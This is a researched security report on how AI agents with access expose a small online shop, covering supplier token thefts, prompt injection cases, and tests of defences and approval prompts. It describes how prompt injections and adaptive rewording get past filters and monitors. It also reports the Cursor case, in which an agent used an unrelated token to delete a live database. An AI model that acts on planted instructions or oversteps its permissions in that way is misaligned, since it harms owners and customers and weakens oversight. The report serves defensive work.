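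Every method in the instructions attacks server-side scripts, and none of these accounts involves a victim's own agent. The campaign still matters to owners who let an agent write code, because the attacking agents looked for a file-upload form as their foothold, and a careless upload script written by the owner's agent would save them most of the 23 hours. An unexpected upload form in a hidden directory is a sign of a break-in.

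The attacker left its own panels open, as did the owners of the agent dashboards that Censys counts. The panels displayed passwords and API keys, many of them stolen from the targets, and one page exposed root access to the server where the group stored the data it took. A scanning tool found that 11% of the secrets still worked.

The security company Gambit linked one wave of attacks by AI agents to break-ins at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 card records. Unit 42 describes an attacker who directed a DeepSeek agent through a messaging app. The agent looked for targets in FOFA, collected attack tools and started attacks without help, but the confirmed damage came from what the attacker did by hand.

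### Recorded attacks on agent connectors

Connectors have drawn far fewer recorded attack attempts than PHP, which has drawn millions. Attackers have tried to exploit the flaws in AI Engine's MCP server, but those attempts don't show that anyone got in, and the reports on Royal MCP listed no exploitation. The MCP requests in Santander Pelaez's logs reached a server that had no connector. Criminals have had more success with other software used with agents, such as LiteLLM.

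The numbers are low partly because there are few targets. An attacker with a way to attack cPanel can use it almost anywhere, while one with a way to attack AI Engine's connector first has to find the sites that turned it on.

Attacks on connectors are also hard to count separately from attacks on other scripts. A WordPress connector is a plugin, and attacks on it arrive as ordinary web requests, so they may be recorded as plugin attacks. A group like WP-SHELLSTORM, which automatically tries a list of known flaws, could add a connector's flaw to that list without changing anything else.

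An attack through a support ticket is even harder to find in the records, because it may leave only permitted commands run from the agent's usual account.

### What the counts leave out

Many attack figures come from companies that sell firewalls. These companies see the requests sent to their customers, who are not typical site owners because they pay for protection and may also update more often. The companies usually count the requests they blocked, which shows that somebody is trying a method but doesn't show whether it works on sites without the firewall.

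Not all of the attempts are hostile. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* examined about 250,000 requests that the company's firewall had recorded from tools named after the PHP flaws. About a third carried labels presenting them as defensive, for example as authorised checks. Anyone can write such a label, so some may be false, but security teams and researchers certainly account for part of the traffic. Treating all 250,000 requests as attacks would therefore exaggerate the danger, and the figure is not a count of break-ins.

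Records of successful attacks have a different bias, because many exist only because the criminals made mistakes. NorForge, Check Point, the investigators of WP-SHELLSTORM and the researchers who found spies using the cPanel flaw all relied on servers or folders that the attackers had left open. Careful attackers are missing from these records. Fagerland found no obvious government activity on the open Cairn panels and assumed that government attackers know how to secure a dashboard.

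Visible damage is also easier to count. Ransomware renames thousands of files, and a scanner can find them from outside. The group that altered cPanel's login page had been active since at least 2020, according to XLab. Somebody uploaded a backdoor connected with the group to a malware-checking service in 2022, and the backdoor still had no detections four years later. The number of servers the group controls is unknown.

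### Ranking the parts

With those reservations, the evidence supports an order. The last column gives what an agent's access adds to each part.

| Rank | Part | Evidence of break-ins | What an agent's access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosting control panel | 44,000 cPanel servers likely compromised; files encrypted on at least 7,135 | A token that works without the login page |
| 2 | Server-side scripts | Nearly 2,000, over 1,000 and "thousands" of WordPress sites in three campaigns; reportedly over 100 shops in a fourth | New code that nobody may have reviewed, and the connector plugin itself |
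| 3 | Database open to the internet | Ransom or deletion notes on 30,515 systems in a five-year study | A reason to accept connections from outside |
| 4 | PHP itself | 24 firewalls, one management server and some decoys | Nothing directly |
| 5 | Agent connector | Attempts, with little evidence of success | The connector exists only for the agent |

The control panel ranks first by number of machines, each of which may hold many sites, but scripts rank first by number of campaigns because unrelated groups used them throughout the year. The panel's total comes almost entirely from one flaw, and without it scripts would lead by a wide margin. On a server whose host installed the April fix quickly, an old plugin is probably now the greater danger to the shop.

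The database's rank is the least certain, because the study of ransom notes covered exposed databases of every kind over five years, and many had nothing to do with a website. On shared hosting, a WordPress database often accepts connections only from its own server. If the owner opens it to any address so that an agent on a laptop can connect, only the password protects it from ransom attackers.

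The table has no row for stolen logins because they are a way into the first three parts, and none of these investigations counted them. They may be common. The altered cPanel login page collected the login of every customer who signed in, and each stolen login could give an intruder access to a site even if its software had no flaws.

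## Breaches that passed through an AI tool's access

An attacker who breaks into an AI tool's supplier can use the credentials stored there to enter many customers' accounts. Investigators have reconstructed two such breaches in some detail, one at the hosting company Vercel in 2026 and one through the website chatbot Drift in 2025. In both, the attacker used access that customers had already granted and did not have to trick an AI agent.

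### From an office assistant to Vercel's customers

The web hosting company Vercel announced on 19 April 2026 that an intruder had entered its internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which often contain passwords and API keys.

The intrusion began at another company, Context.ai. In June 2025 it had released an office suite in which AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Once a user approved this, Context.ai held an OAuth token that gave it access to the account without a password. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and chose "Allow All". Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but its Google settings seem to have let employees grant that much access on their own.

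According to the two companies, the intruder then took these steps:

1. In March 2026 the intruder got into Context.ai's servers at Amazon. Context.ai noticed, hired investigators and shut the servers down, but did not realise that the intruder had probably copied its users' tokens.
2. The intruder used a copied token to take over the Vercel employee's Google account.
3. From there they got into the employee's Vercel account and then into one of Vercel's internal environments.
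4. They listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that nobody had marked as sensitive.

Vercel (2026) has not explained exactly how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel account. According to CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, the company also did not say which internal systems the intruder reached.

Context.ai needed the token so that its agents could work in the employee's account, but anyone who stole it could use the same access. The attack did not depend on an error by a language model. Changing the employee's Google password might not have ended the thief's access, because OAuth tokens can remain valid after a password change (Trend Micro, *The Vercel Breach*, 2026).

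The shop's owner could be exposed to a similar attack without using Vercel. If an AI assistant has full access to the owner's email, anyone who steals the assistant's token can request a WordPress password reset and read the emailed link.

### What the intruder did not reach, and what Vercel changed

Vercel encrypts all environment variables, but its systems could decrypt the ordinary ones to show them to developers in the dashboard, and the intruder gained the same ability. A site can use a variable marked sensitive, but nobody can display it after it is saved. Vercel found no evidence that the intruder had read any of these. It also checked its published software packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm (the main directory of JavaScript packages) and the security company Socket, and they found no tampering. The packages include Next.js, and a malicious release of it could have reached far more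 sites than the stolen variables did.

The protection for sensitive variables seems to have worked, but developers had to turn it on for each variable. An owner who pasted in a database password and overlooked this setting left the password readable.

Vercel first described the victims as a "limited subset" of customers. It later searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional accounts, but it never published a total. The search also found a few other accounts that had apparently been compromised by unrelated means.

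In April Vercel reversed the default. Its command-line tool began treating new variables for live sites and previews as sensitive unless the developer opted out, according to NewReleases' *vercel@51.8.0*. Variables for development cannot have this protection. By late August Vercel had replaced the sensitive setting with a choice between two types, Config and Secret, according to its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. Developers can read a Config value again later, but not a Secret.

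Secrets can also leak through the logs that record how a site was built. Since July, Vercel has blacked out sensitive values in these logs, but only those of 32 characters or more, so a shorter database password could still appear (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). Vercel does not link this change to the breach.

All these changes prevent people from reading a secret back, but the running site still has to use it, so an intruder who can run code in the application may still obtain it. The changes also don't protect secrets the intruder copied in the spring. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not be enough, because a copied database password works until the owner changes it. The company closed the incident on 16 October.

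### Claims about the Vercel breach that nobody has confirmed

Outside accounts of the breach added several details, some of them doubtful. The best supported is that the breach began when a Context.ai employee looked for programs to cheat at the online game Roblox. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords, infected the employee's computer in February 2026. Hudson Rock, which collects and sells data from such infections, had no other infection on record for Context.ai and called the link between this one and the breach "highly probable".

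That evidence shows that somebody stole the employee's logins, but not that the intruder used them. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention malware.

Trend Micro also corrected its first account. It had dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024, almost two years too early, and described a much wider exposure of customers' secrets. According to the corrected version, the intrusion lasted about two months and exposed only particular teams' accounts.

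Sources also disagree about how the employee connected the tool. Context.ai points to the office suite, while the security company OX Security blames a Context.ai browser extension, according to The Hacker News (2026). Either could have produced a token with wide access to the Google account.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped the intruder, who moved very fast and understood Vercel's systems well. An ordinary script can also be fast, and Rauch published no evidence that would distinguish AI from a script. A seller using the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered the stolen data for $2 million. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an imposter.

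One customer said that OpenAI had warned on 10 April of a leaked API key that existed only in Vercel. If that is right, at least one stolen secret was circulating nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro cautions that a single customer's report does not prove that Vercel already knew of the breach.

### Drift and the support tickets

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer records and support tickets. Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection, which gave the program behind the public chat window ongoing access to the customer's private database.

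Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate the breach and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then later got into Drift's servers at Amazon and took customers' tokens.

It is less certain how the intruder got into GitHub and how they moved from there into Amazon. In September 2025, nobody knew how the intruder had got into the GitHub account, according to The Hacker News (2025). Mandiant reported in its final summary that the intruder used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, but did not explain where those tokens came from. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) concludes that the intruder got into Amazon using credentials that Salesloft kept in GitHub. This fits Mandiant's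 findings, although the summary does not state it directly.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the stolen tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder then searched the exported text for passwords and keys to other services. The theft at first seemed to affect only the Salesforce connection, but on 28 August the Google investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

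Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of what the intruder did in its Salesforce account.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder logs in with Drift's credential and lists the kinds of record |
| 13–14 August | They study how Cloudflare organises its tickets and how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16 August | They count the tickets |
| 17 August | They export the text of the tickets in just over three minutes and delete the export job |
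| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Cloudflare, a security company, learned of the theft from its suppliers six days after the export. It could reconstruct the attack because some logs remained after the intruder deleted the job. The tickets contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, presumably because customers had pasted them in. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them. The intruder did not get the tickets' attachments or enter Cloudflare's own services.

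A chat window that passes on visitors' messages has little need to export every past ticket, and a token that could only create tickets would have been almost useless to the intruder. Restricting the token to the IP addresses Drift used, which Salesloft knew, would also have helped, and Cloudflare now recommends such limits. The restriction might still have failed, because the intruder had access to Drift's own servers and might have sent the requests from there.

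The shop's tickets carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Customers may write passwords or card details into the support form, so a chatbot's token for reading tickets can expose those as well as names and addresses.

### An AI assistant with its debug page open

Vercel and Drift lost control of tokens held by a supplier. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI* (Rehme, Piontek and Marx, 2026) describes a much shorter route that testers at the security company SRLabs found to the tokens behind one large organisation's AI assistant. The paper calls the work a routine review of a publicly accessible assistant, but does not name the organisation or say whether it had agreed to the review in advance.

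The assistant's web page loaded a JavaScript file that contained the address of the server behind it, which the browser needs to send requests. The server ran on Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, with debug mode switched on. In this mode, Django responds to an error with a detailed page meant for the developer. The testers sent one malformed request without logging in, and the error page listed every address on the server, the assistant's instructions, and the environment variables, which included an administrator's name and password.

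The login worked on Django's admin panel, which had no second login step and accepted connections from anywhere. The testers could read every conversation, open users' uploaded files, create and delete accounts, and change the assistant's settings. An intruder with this access could rewrite the assistant's instructions in the panel without needing a prompt injection.

The panel also displayed live tokens that the organisation's Microsoft login service had issued to users. The testers used one token to make a single request, which returned a user's profile. According to its permissions, the token could look up every profile in the organisation's directory, which contained millions of accounts. The organisation has since fixed the faults.

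Several ordinary precautions would each have broken this chain. Debug mode should run only on a developer's own computer. An admin panel should require a second login step and should not show working tokens to anyone. A better password would also have mattered. Rehme and colleagues remark that a public list of common passwords would have contained this one, so an attacker could have guessed it without using the debug page.

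The testers never attacked the model, so a stronger model would have made no difference. They argue that companies rush to launch AI assistants and look for danger in the model while neglecting the server around it. One case cannot show how often that happens, but it does show why the neglect is dangerous. An AI assistant tends to accumulate access to documents, calendars and user accounts, so a leaked debug page can expose more than it would on an ordinary website.

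### Breaches in which somebody did trick an agent

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a confirmed breach of a live website through stored prompt injection. The nearest case involves the release process of Cline, an AI coding tool. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent with broad privileges to sort the problem reports that anyone with a GitHub account can post on the project's page. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed that a malicious report could make the agent tamper with files that the release process later reused, exposing the tokens for publishing new versions.

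Adnan Khan, a security researcher, published the flaw on 9 February 2026, and Cline's developers removed the agent about half an hour later. On 17 February somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed the agent OpenClaw on the computers of people who updated. According to Cline's post-mortem, which skybrian (2026) quotes, the exposure lasted about eight hours and the rest of the package was unchanged. Removing the agent had closed the hole but had not cancelled the token, which Cline revoked only after the unauthorised release.

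Khan had tested the attack on a copy of the project and denies any part in the release, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) concludes that an unknown person exploited the flaw Khan had described. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) suggests that this person may have found the flaw independently, because an account with a name imitating GitHub's own had opened and closed a series of test reports on 31 January. The same path from a stranger's text to a stolen credential threatens the shop's support form, although in this case it led to developers' computers rather than a website's database.

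In another case, attackers took over accounts on a live service by asking the agent directly. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people with their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that from 31 May, instructions circulated on Telegram for getting the assistant to add a new email address to somebody else's Instagram account and reset the password. Vandals briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the problem and said it was fixed, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

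The assistant was a confused deputy, because it could change any account for a person who was entitled to change only one. If the tool for changing the email address had required proof of ownership, such as a code sent to the existing address, the wording of the request would not have mattered.

Criminals use stored injections outside laboratories. In March 2026, Unit 42 reported hidden instructions on live websites, aimed at visiting AI systems that summarise pages or review advertisements, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* (2026).

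### Agents that delete a database with no intruder present

An agent with access can do severe damage even when nobody attacks it. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent ran into a login problem, found a token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file, and deleted a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could delete data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms that the token covered the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens,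 but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane resorted to a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records before Railway recovered all the data. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that its API now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. An intruder with the same token could have deleted the volume on purpose, perhaps after copying the data.

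### How many breaches go unreported

Google knew of at least 700 victims of the Drift theft, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. By early September 2025, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed they were affected, about 3% of that number. More companies may have confirmed it later, and others may have told their customers privately.

Vercel's bulletin warns that the theft at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations, but the published accounts trace the stolen tokens to only one of them. Some of the others may not know they were affected. Context.ai investigated the intrusion in March but learned of the stolen tokens only when Vercel supplied information in April. Cloudflare also depended on a warning from its suppliers. The owner of a small shop is less likely to receive a warning, and may no longer have logs to check when one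 arrives.

A stolen token produces ordinary requests from an authorised account, so scans can't fill the gap as they did for the cPanel flaw. If a thief copies the agent's token from the shop owner's laptop, an investigator may well record the case as a stolen password and not mention AI.

Public registers can also lead to overcounting when they list researchers' findings as attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry, classifies flaws in Microsoft and Salesforce agents as exploited in practice and as having caused direct harm. However, its summary describes flaws that the security company Capsule Security had discovered and the two vendors had patched.

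The published cases are also a poor sample of those that happened. Vercel and Cloudflare have security staff, customers who expect an explanation, and enough prominence for journalists to follow up. Both companies have reputations to protect when they describe a breach, and CyberScoop notes that Vercel and Context.ai each partly blamed the other. No one publishes how many AI tools hold tokens to customers' accounts, so there is no total to compare the known thefts with.

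## What protective measures have been shown to do

Nobody knows how many breaches happen through AI agents, so nobody can count how many a protective measure prevents. Researchers have tested some measures against staged attacks. Other measures are only recommended, but an untested measure can still be reliable when the software itself enforces the limit, as a database does when it blocks writes from a read-only account.

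### Keeping planted text away from the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper applies these designs to ten kinds of agent, including one that answers questions about a company's data.

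In the usual form of that agent, the model writes an SQL query, reads the result and decides whether to write another. In the safer form, the model reads only the question, then writes a query and some Python code to analyse or chart the result. The database runs the query, the code processes the rows, and the answer goes to the person who asked, without the model reading it. If the shop's owner asks how many tickets arrived each week, the code treats a ticket containing a planted instruction as ordinary data.

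This makes the agent less useful. If a query searches for "United Kingdom" but the orders table uses "UK", the model can't see that the query returned nothing, so the owner has to notice and ask again. Questions that need only one query and a chart work as before.

The design doesn't protect against attacks by the person asking the question, who may be a stranger if the agent is a public chatbot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, but they point out that the code could still put private data into a chart. They analysed the design but didn't test it with attacks. Their reasoning is convincing for malicious text stored in the database, as long as the code never passes that text to a model, for example to summarise it.

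An agent that answers tickets has to read them, so the shop needs a different design for that job. One model has the tools but never sees a ticket. A second model reads the ticket and writes a reply, but has no tools. Ordinary code handles the reply so that the first model never sees it. An instruction planted in a ticket can still spoil the reply to that ticket, but it can't make the agent change a price. The second model can still reveal anything it has received, so it should get only that customer's orders.

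### Rules about where data may go

Another approach lets the agent write any query and has the database filter the result. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) call this data flow control in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*. Unlike ordinary permissions, which control who may read a table, data flow rules control which rows may contribute to a result.

Their rule against prompt injection adds a column to every table that records whether each row has been checked. Text from customers starts as unchecked. The system rewrites the agent's queries so that the results leave out anything derived from an unchecked row. If a query combines products with their reviews, a product paired with an unchecked review disappears from the results. The agent sees the review only after a filter or a person has marked it as safe.

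The rule is strict, as Summers and colleagues acknowledge. It would hide even a count of all tickets if one of them was unchecked, although a number can't carry an instruction. The protection also depends on the quality of the check, because a planted instruction that gets past a weak filter reaches the agent like any other text.

The published results concern speed. Summers and colleagues found that their rules added almost no time to most of a standard set of database queries. Recording the full origin of each result instead added at least ten times as much. The rule they timed dropped results based on too few rows and was unrelated to injection. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports a similar result for five database systems, including PostgreSQL but not the shop's MySQL, although the method should work with any relational database.

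The rules also apply to each query separately, so an attacker could subtract one permitted total from another to work out what a single customer spent. The 2025 paper lists rules that cover a series of queries as an open research problem.

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extended the idea from queries to an agent's other tools and did test it against attacks. Their system records the source of each value in a tool call and checks it before the call runs. If a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, the system accepts a product number from the user's order history but blocks one from an advertisement in an email and reports the problem to the agent.

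Across four benchmarks, average attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. On one benchmark, agents also completed 12.7 percentage points more of their tasks, because the system's message returned diverted agents to their work. In an experiment with one model, three versions of the system all reduced attack success to about zero. Compared with no defence, stopping the agent at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points, a vague warning lowered it by 10.5, and a specific explanation raised it by 6.5.

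The attackers in these tests did not revise their texts. A language model wrote the rules for each task and the researchers checked them by hand, and some turned out too strict. A shop owner would have to write and check rules for every kind of job the agent does.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against fixed attack texts and against texts that a language model had revised. The attacker had six rounds of revision and learned only how often each text succeeded, which is roughly what an outsider could see. The table gives some of the results for agents running GPT-4o-mini.

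| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed texts | Success of revised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes planted instructions from what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Keeps tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

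The filters have to recognise an attack, so an attacker can defeat them by rewording it. DRIFT restricts what the agent may do, but it also relies on a model to judge some of the text, which weakened it. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from and which Supabase recommends to developers, was the most effective defence overall.

All of these defenses reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut it by between a quarter and a half because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, lowered it by at most 7 points.

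Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the text the agent reads, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Revised attacks got past PIGuard on 54.2% of such tasks, compared with 17.3% of tasks where the user had specified everything. With Progent or DRIFT, the rate was at most 11% for every kind of task. The shop's owner would therefore be safer asking for a draft reply to one ticket than telling the agent to do whatever the new tickets ask.

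Most of the models in these tests were small or old. Newer ones resist fixed attack texts much better, but they may not resist a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of AI agents that shared notes while looking for texts that worked. These groups succeeded against models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and more capable attackers did better.

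The researchers tested the models alone, with Gemini's external safeguards switched off. The planted instructions also called for harmless actions, so the models had less reason to refuse them than a ticket telling them to create an Administrator. Kurakin and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker could combine several harmless steps to cause harm.

### Checks in the connector

None of this helps if an attacker calls the connector directly. The WordPress Developer Blog advises developers to make every ability check for the smallest right that its action requires. A stricter check closed the first flaw in the AI Engine plugin, which is good evidence that this works. However, the sign-in that the developer added later had the same fault, which suggests that one check isn't enough. Permission checks also don't stop an attacker who injects instructions into the agent or steals its token,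 because the attacker then acts with the agent's own rights.

Leaving tools off until the owner enables them reduces the number of sites that a flaw can affect. AI Engine's two 2025 flaws affected only sites whose owners had turned on the relevant settings. The WordPress Developer Blog suggests mainly read-only abilities for connectors on the public internet. An owner who wants an agent to change prices can't follow that advice completely, but can enable product editing and leave the rest off.

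The MCP standard has become stricter. The July 2026 specification requires a server to check that a token was issued for that server (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an attacker can no longer take a token the owner gave to another service and use it at the shop. The rule doesn't determine what the token's holder may do. For example, the token in AI Engine's sign-in flaw was genuine and came from the right site, but it belonged to a Subscriber. According to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, the same revision strengthens authorization for web connectors and removes sessions, so an intruder has no session to take over.

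Many protective measures remain optional. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that many connectors had no login, and that those with one often didn't separate permission to read from permission to delete. It also warned that a connector can change its tools after the owner has approved it, often without a new request for approval. In one demonstration, a malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and a different one after its second use. The user's AI application then passed on private WhatsApp messages.

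The NSA recommends choosing maintained connectors, auditing their code, and running them locally where possible. The WordPress Developer Blog's sample configuration makes auditing difficult. With it, the owner's computer fetches and installs the latest version of the connecting program without asking, so the owner may run code that nobody has reviewed. Specifying a fixed version avoids this, but the owner then has to install security updates by hand.

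### The agent's account and tokens

Giving the agent a separate WordPress user with few permissions limits what an attacker can do by planting instructions or stealing the agent's credentials, because WordPress applies that user's permissions in both cases. For the price updates, the owner could create a role that can only edit products. The role should not be able to publish unfiltered HTML, because a script in a product description would be as risky as one on an Editor's page.

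A thief could still misuse a restricted account's permissions, for example by setting every price to one cent, so the connector should also refuse large price changes. The account doesn't help if the agent works in the owner's browser, where it has the owner's login. That agent needs a separate browser profile, signed in as the restricted user.

Read-only database roles prevent changes, but an agent that can read every table can still reveal every table, so the role should cover only the tables that the job requires. In the tests of data agents, a container kept hijacked code away from the host machine but couldn't protect data that the agent was allowed to read. Only the database account's permissions can protect that data.

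Short-lived tokens protect against someone finding a copy later, in a backup or on an old laptop. The NSA points out that the MCP standard recommends expiry dates without requiring them. WordPress application passwords have no expiry date. Expiry does little against a thief who acts immediately. The intruder who used Drift's access exported the text of Cloudflare's tickets in just over three minutes. Expiry also fails if the thief can renew the token or has already used it to create another account. The case for short lifetimes is strong, but it rests on reasoning rather than a test.

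### Changes to the site's files

If the agent edits a copy of the site, a forgotten debug page or a disabled protection stays on the copy until the owner publishes the changes. The copy needs its own passwords and tokens. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that could delete the live database. The copy should omit customers' data or replace it with invented records, since it is probably less well protected than the live site.

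The owner should then review the changes before publishing them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how well reviewers keep this up, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents wrote for open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

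Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but they suspect habit because comments dropped. Either way, review is a weaker safeguard for the shop because its owner can't read PHP. The owner can test how the copy behaves, for example by trying to upload something other than an image to the ticket form, or pay somebody to read the code.

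Code review also misses actions that leave no trace in the code, such as adding a cron job or changing the PHP version. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends a separate check for these, along with a way to undo both kinds of change. For the shop, that means a recent backup on a different server, because the ransomware group that exploited the cPanel flaw deleted backups.

Turning off the dashboard's file editor doesn't stop an intruder from installing a plugin. A stricter WordPress setting, `DISALLOW_FILE_MODS`, blocks that too, which closes the usual path from an Administrator account to running code on the server. But it also blocks updates from the dashboard, and outdated plugins are a likely way for attackers to get in. The setting suits owners whose host installs updates another way, but it could do more harm than good on a neglected site.

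Keeping a panel off the public internet means accepting connections only from certain addresses or through a private network. An attacker who couldn't reach a cPanel login page couldn't have exploited the April flaw through it. On shared hosting, though, the hosting company decides who can reach cPanel, and the shop's owner can usually restrict only the pages they control, such as a phpMyAdmin installation or an agent's dashboard. Even when a panel is restricted, a hosting token may still work if the host accepts it at a separate public address.

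### Approval prompts and habit

Asking the owner to approve each tool call may offer little protection because people stop reading the prompts. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes a test of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a separate model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

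Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and a shop owner might look more carefully. But the testers were professionals, and many shop owners would not recognise a dangerous command.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people aren't reviewing them carefully. Other research suggests that people pay less attention to prompts over time. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without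 asking, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do.

The automatic check resists planted text because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text that the tools returned or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in a ticket therefore can't reach it directly. An early version still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, usually because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

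Since testers missed most of the dangerous commands, that advice is hard to defend unless the prompts are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks for approval five times can be safer than one that asks three hundred times, because the reviewer still reads the fifth request. The shop's connector could let the agent look up products without approval and require approval only before it sends a reply or changes a price. The prompt should state the effect in plain words, such as "change the blue mug from €12 to €1", and leave out the technical command.

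As a rough calculation, if each planted ticket has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, 100 tickets have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the owner catches 13.6% of the resulting actions, the chance falls only to 58%. If a check catches 89%, it falls to about 10%. The 58% and 10% figures assume that the rates from the coding study apply to the shop and that the tickets are independent, but real tickets are not.

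### The shop with the measures in place

Suppose the shop's agent signed in with an Administrator's application password and had a cPanel token. The owner revokes both and divides the work between two agents. The product agent signs in as a user who can only edit products, and it never sees reviews. The ticket agent can look up the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket and draft a reply, which the owner sends. The owner makes other changes on a copy of the site, turns on `DISALLOW_FILE_MODS`, and has the host install updates.

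| Way in | What an intruder could reach before | What an intruder can reach now |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a ticket | Anything the agent's tools allowed, up to the whole site | A misleading draft and the sender's own orders |
| The connector's address | An Administrator account, if an ability lacked its check | Nothing, unless the connector has an unknown flaw |
| The agent's stolen credential | The whole site, and with the cPanel token the whole hosting account | Product descriptions and prices |
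| An unsafe script left on the site | The whole site | The whole site, if the script gets past the copy and the review |

The first row depends on the ticket agent starting a new session for each ticket and the shop identifying who wrote the ticket from the customer's login. If sessions carry over between tickets, an instruction in one ticket could make the agent copy another customer's orders into its reply. If the form accepts any email address, a stranger could enter someone else's and have the agent look up that person's orders.

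When these details are right, a hijacked agent can no longer create an Administrator account. The measures do not make the agent harder to fool, so one hundred tickets may still have a 63% chance of hijacking it.

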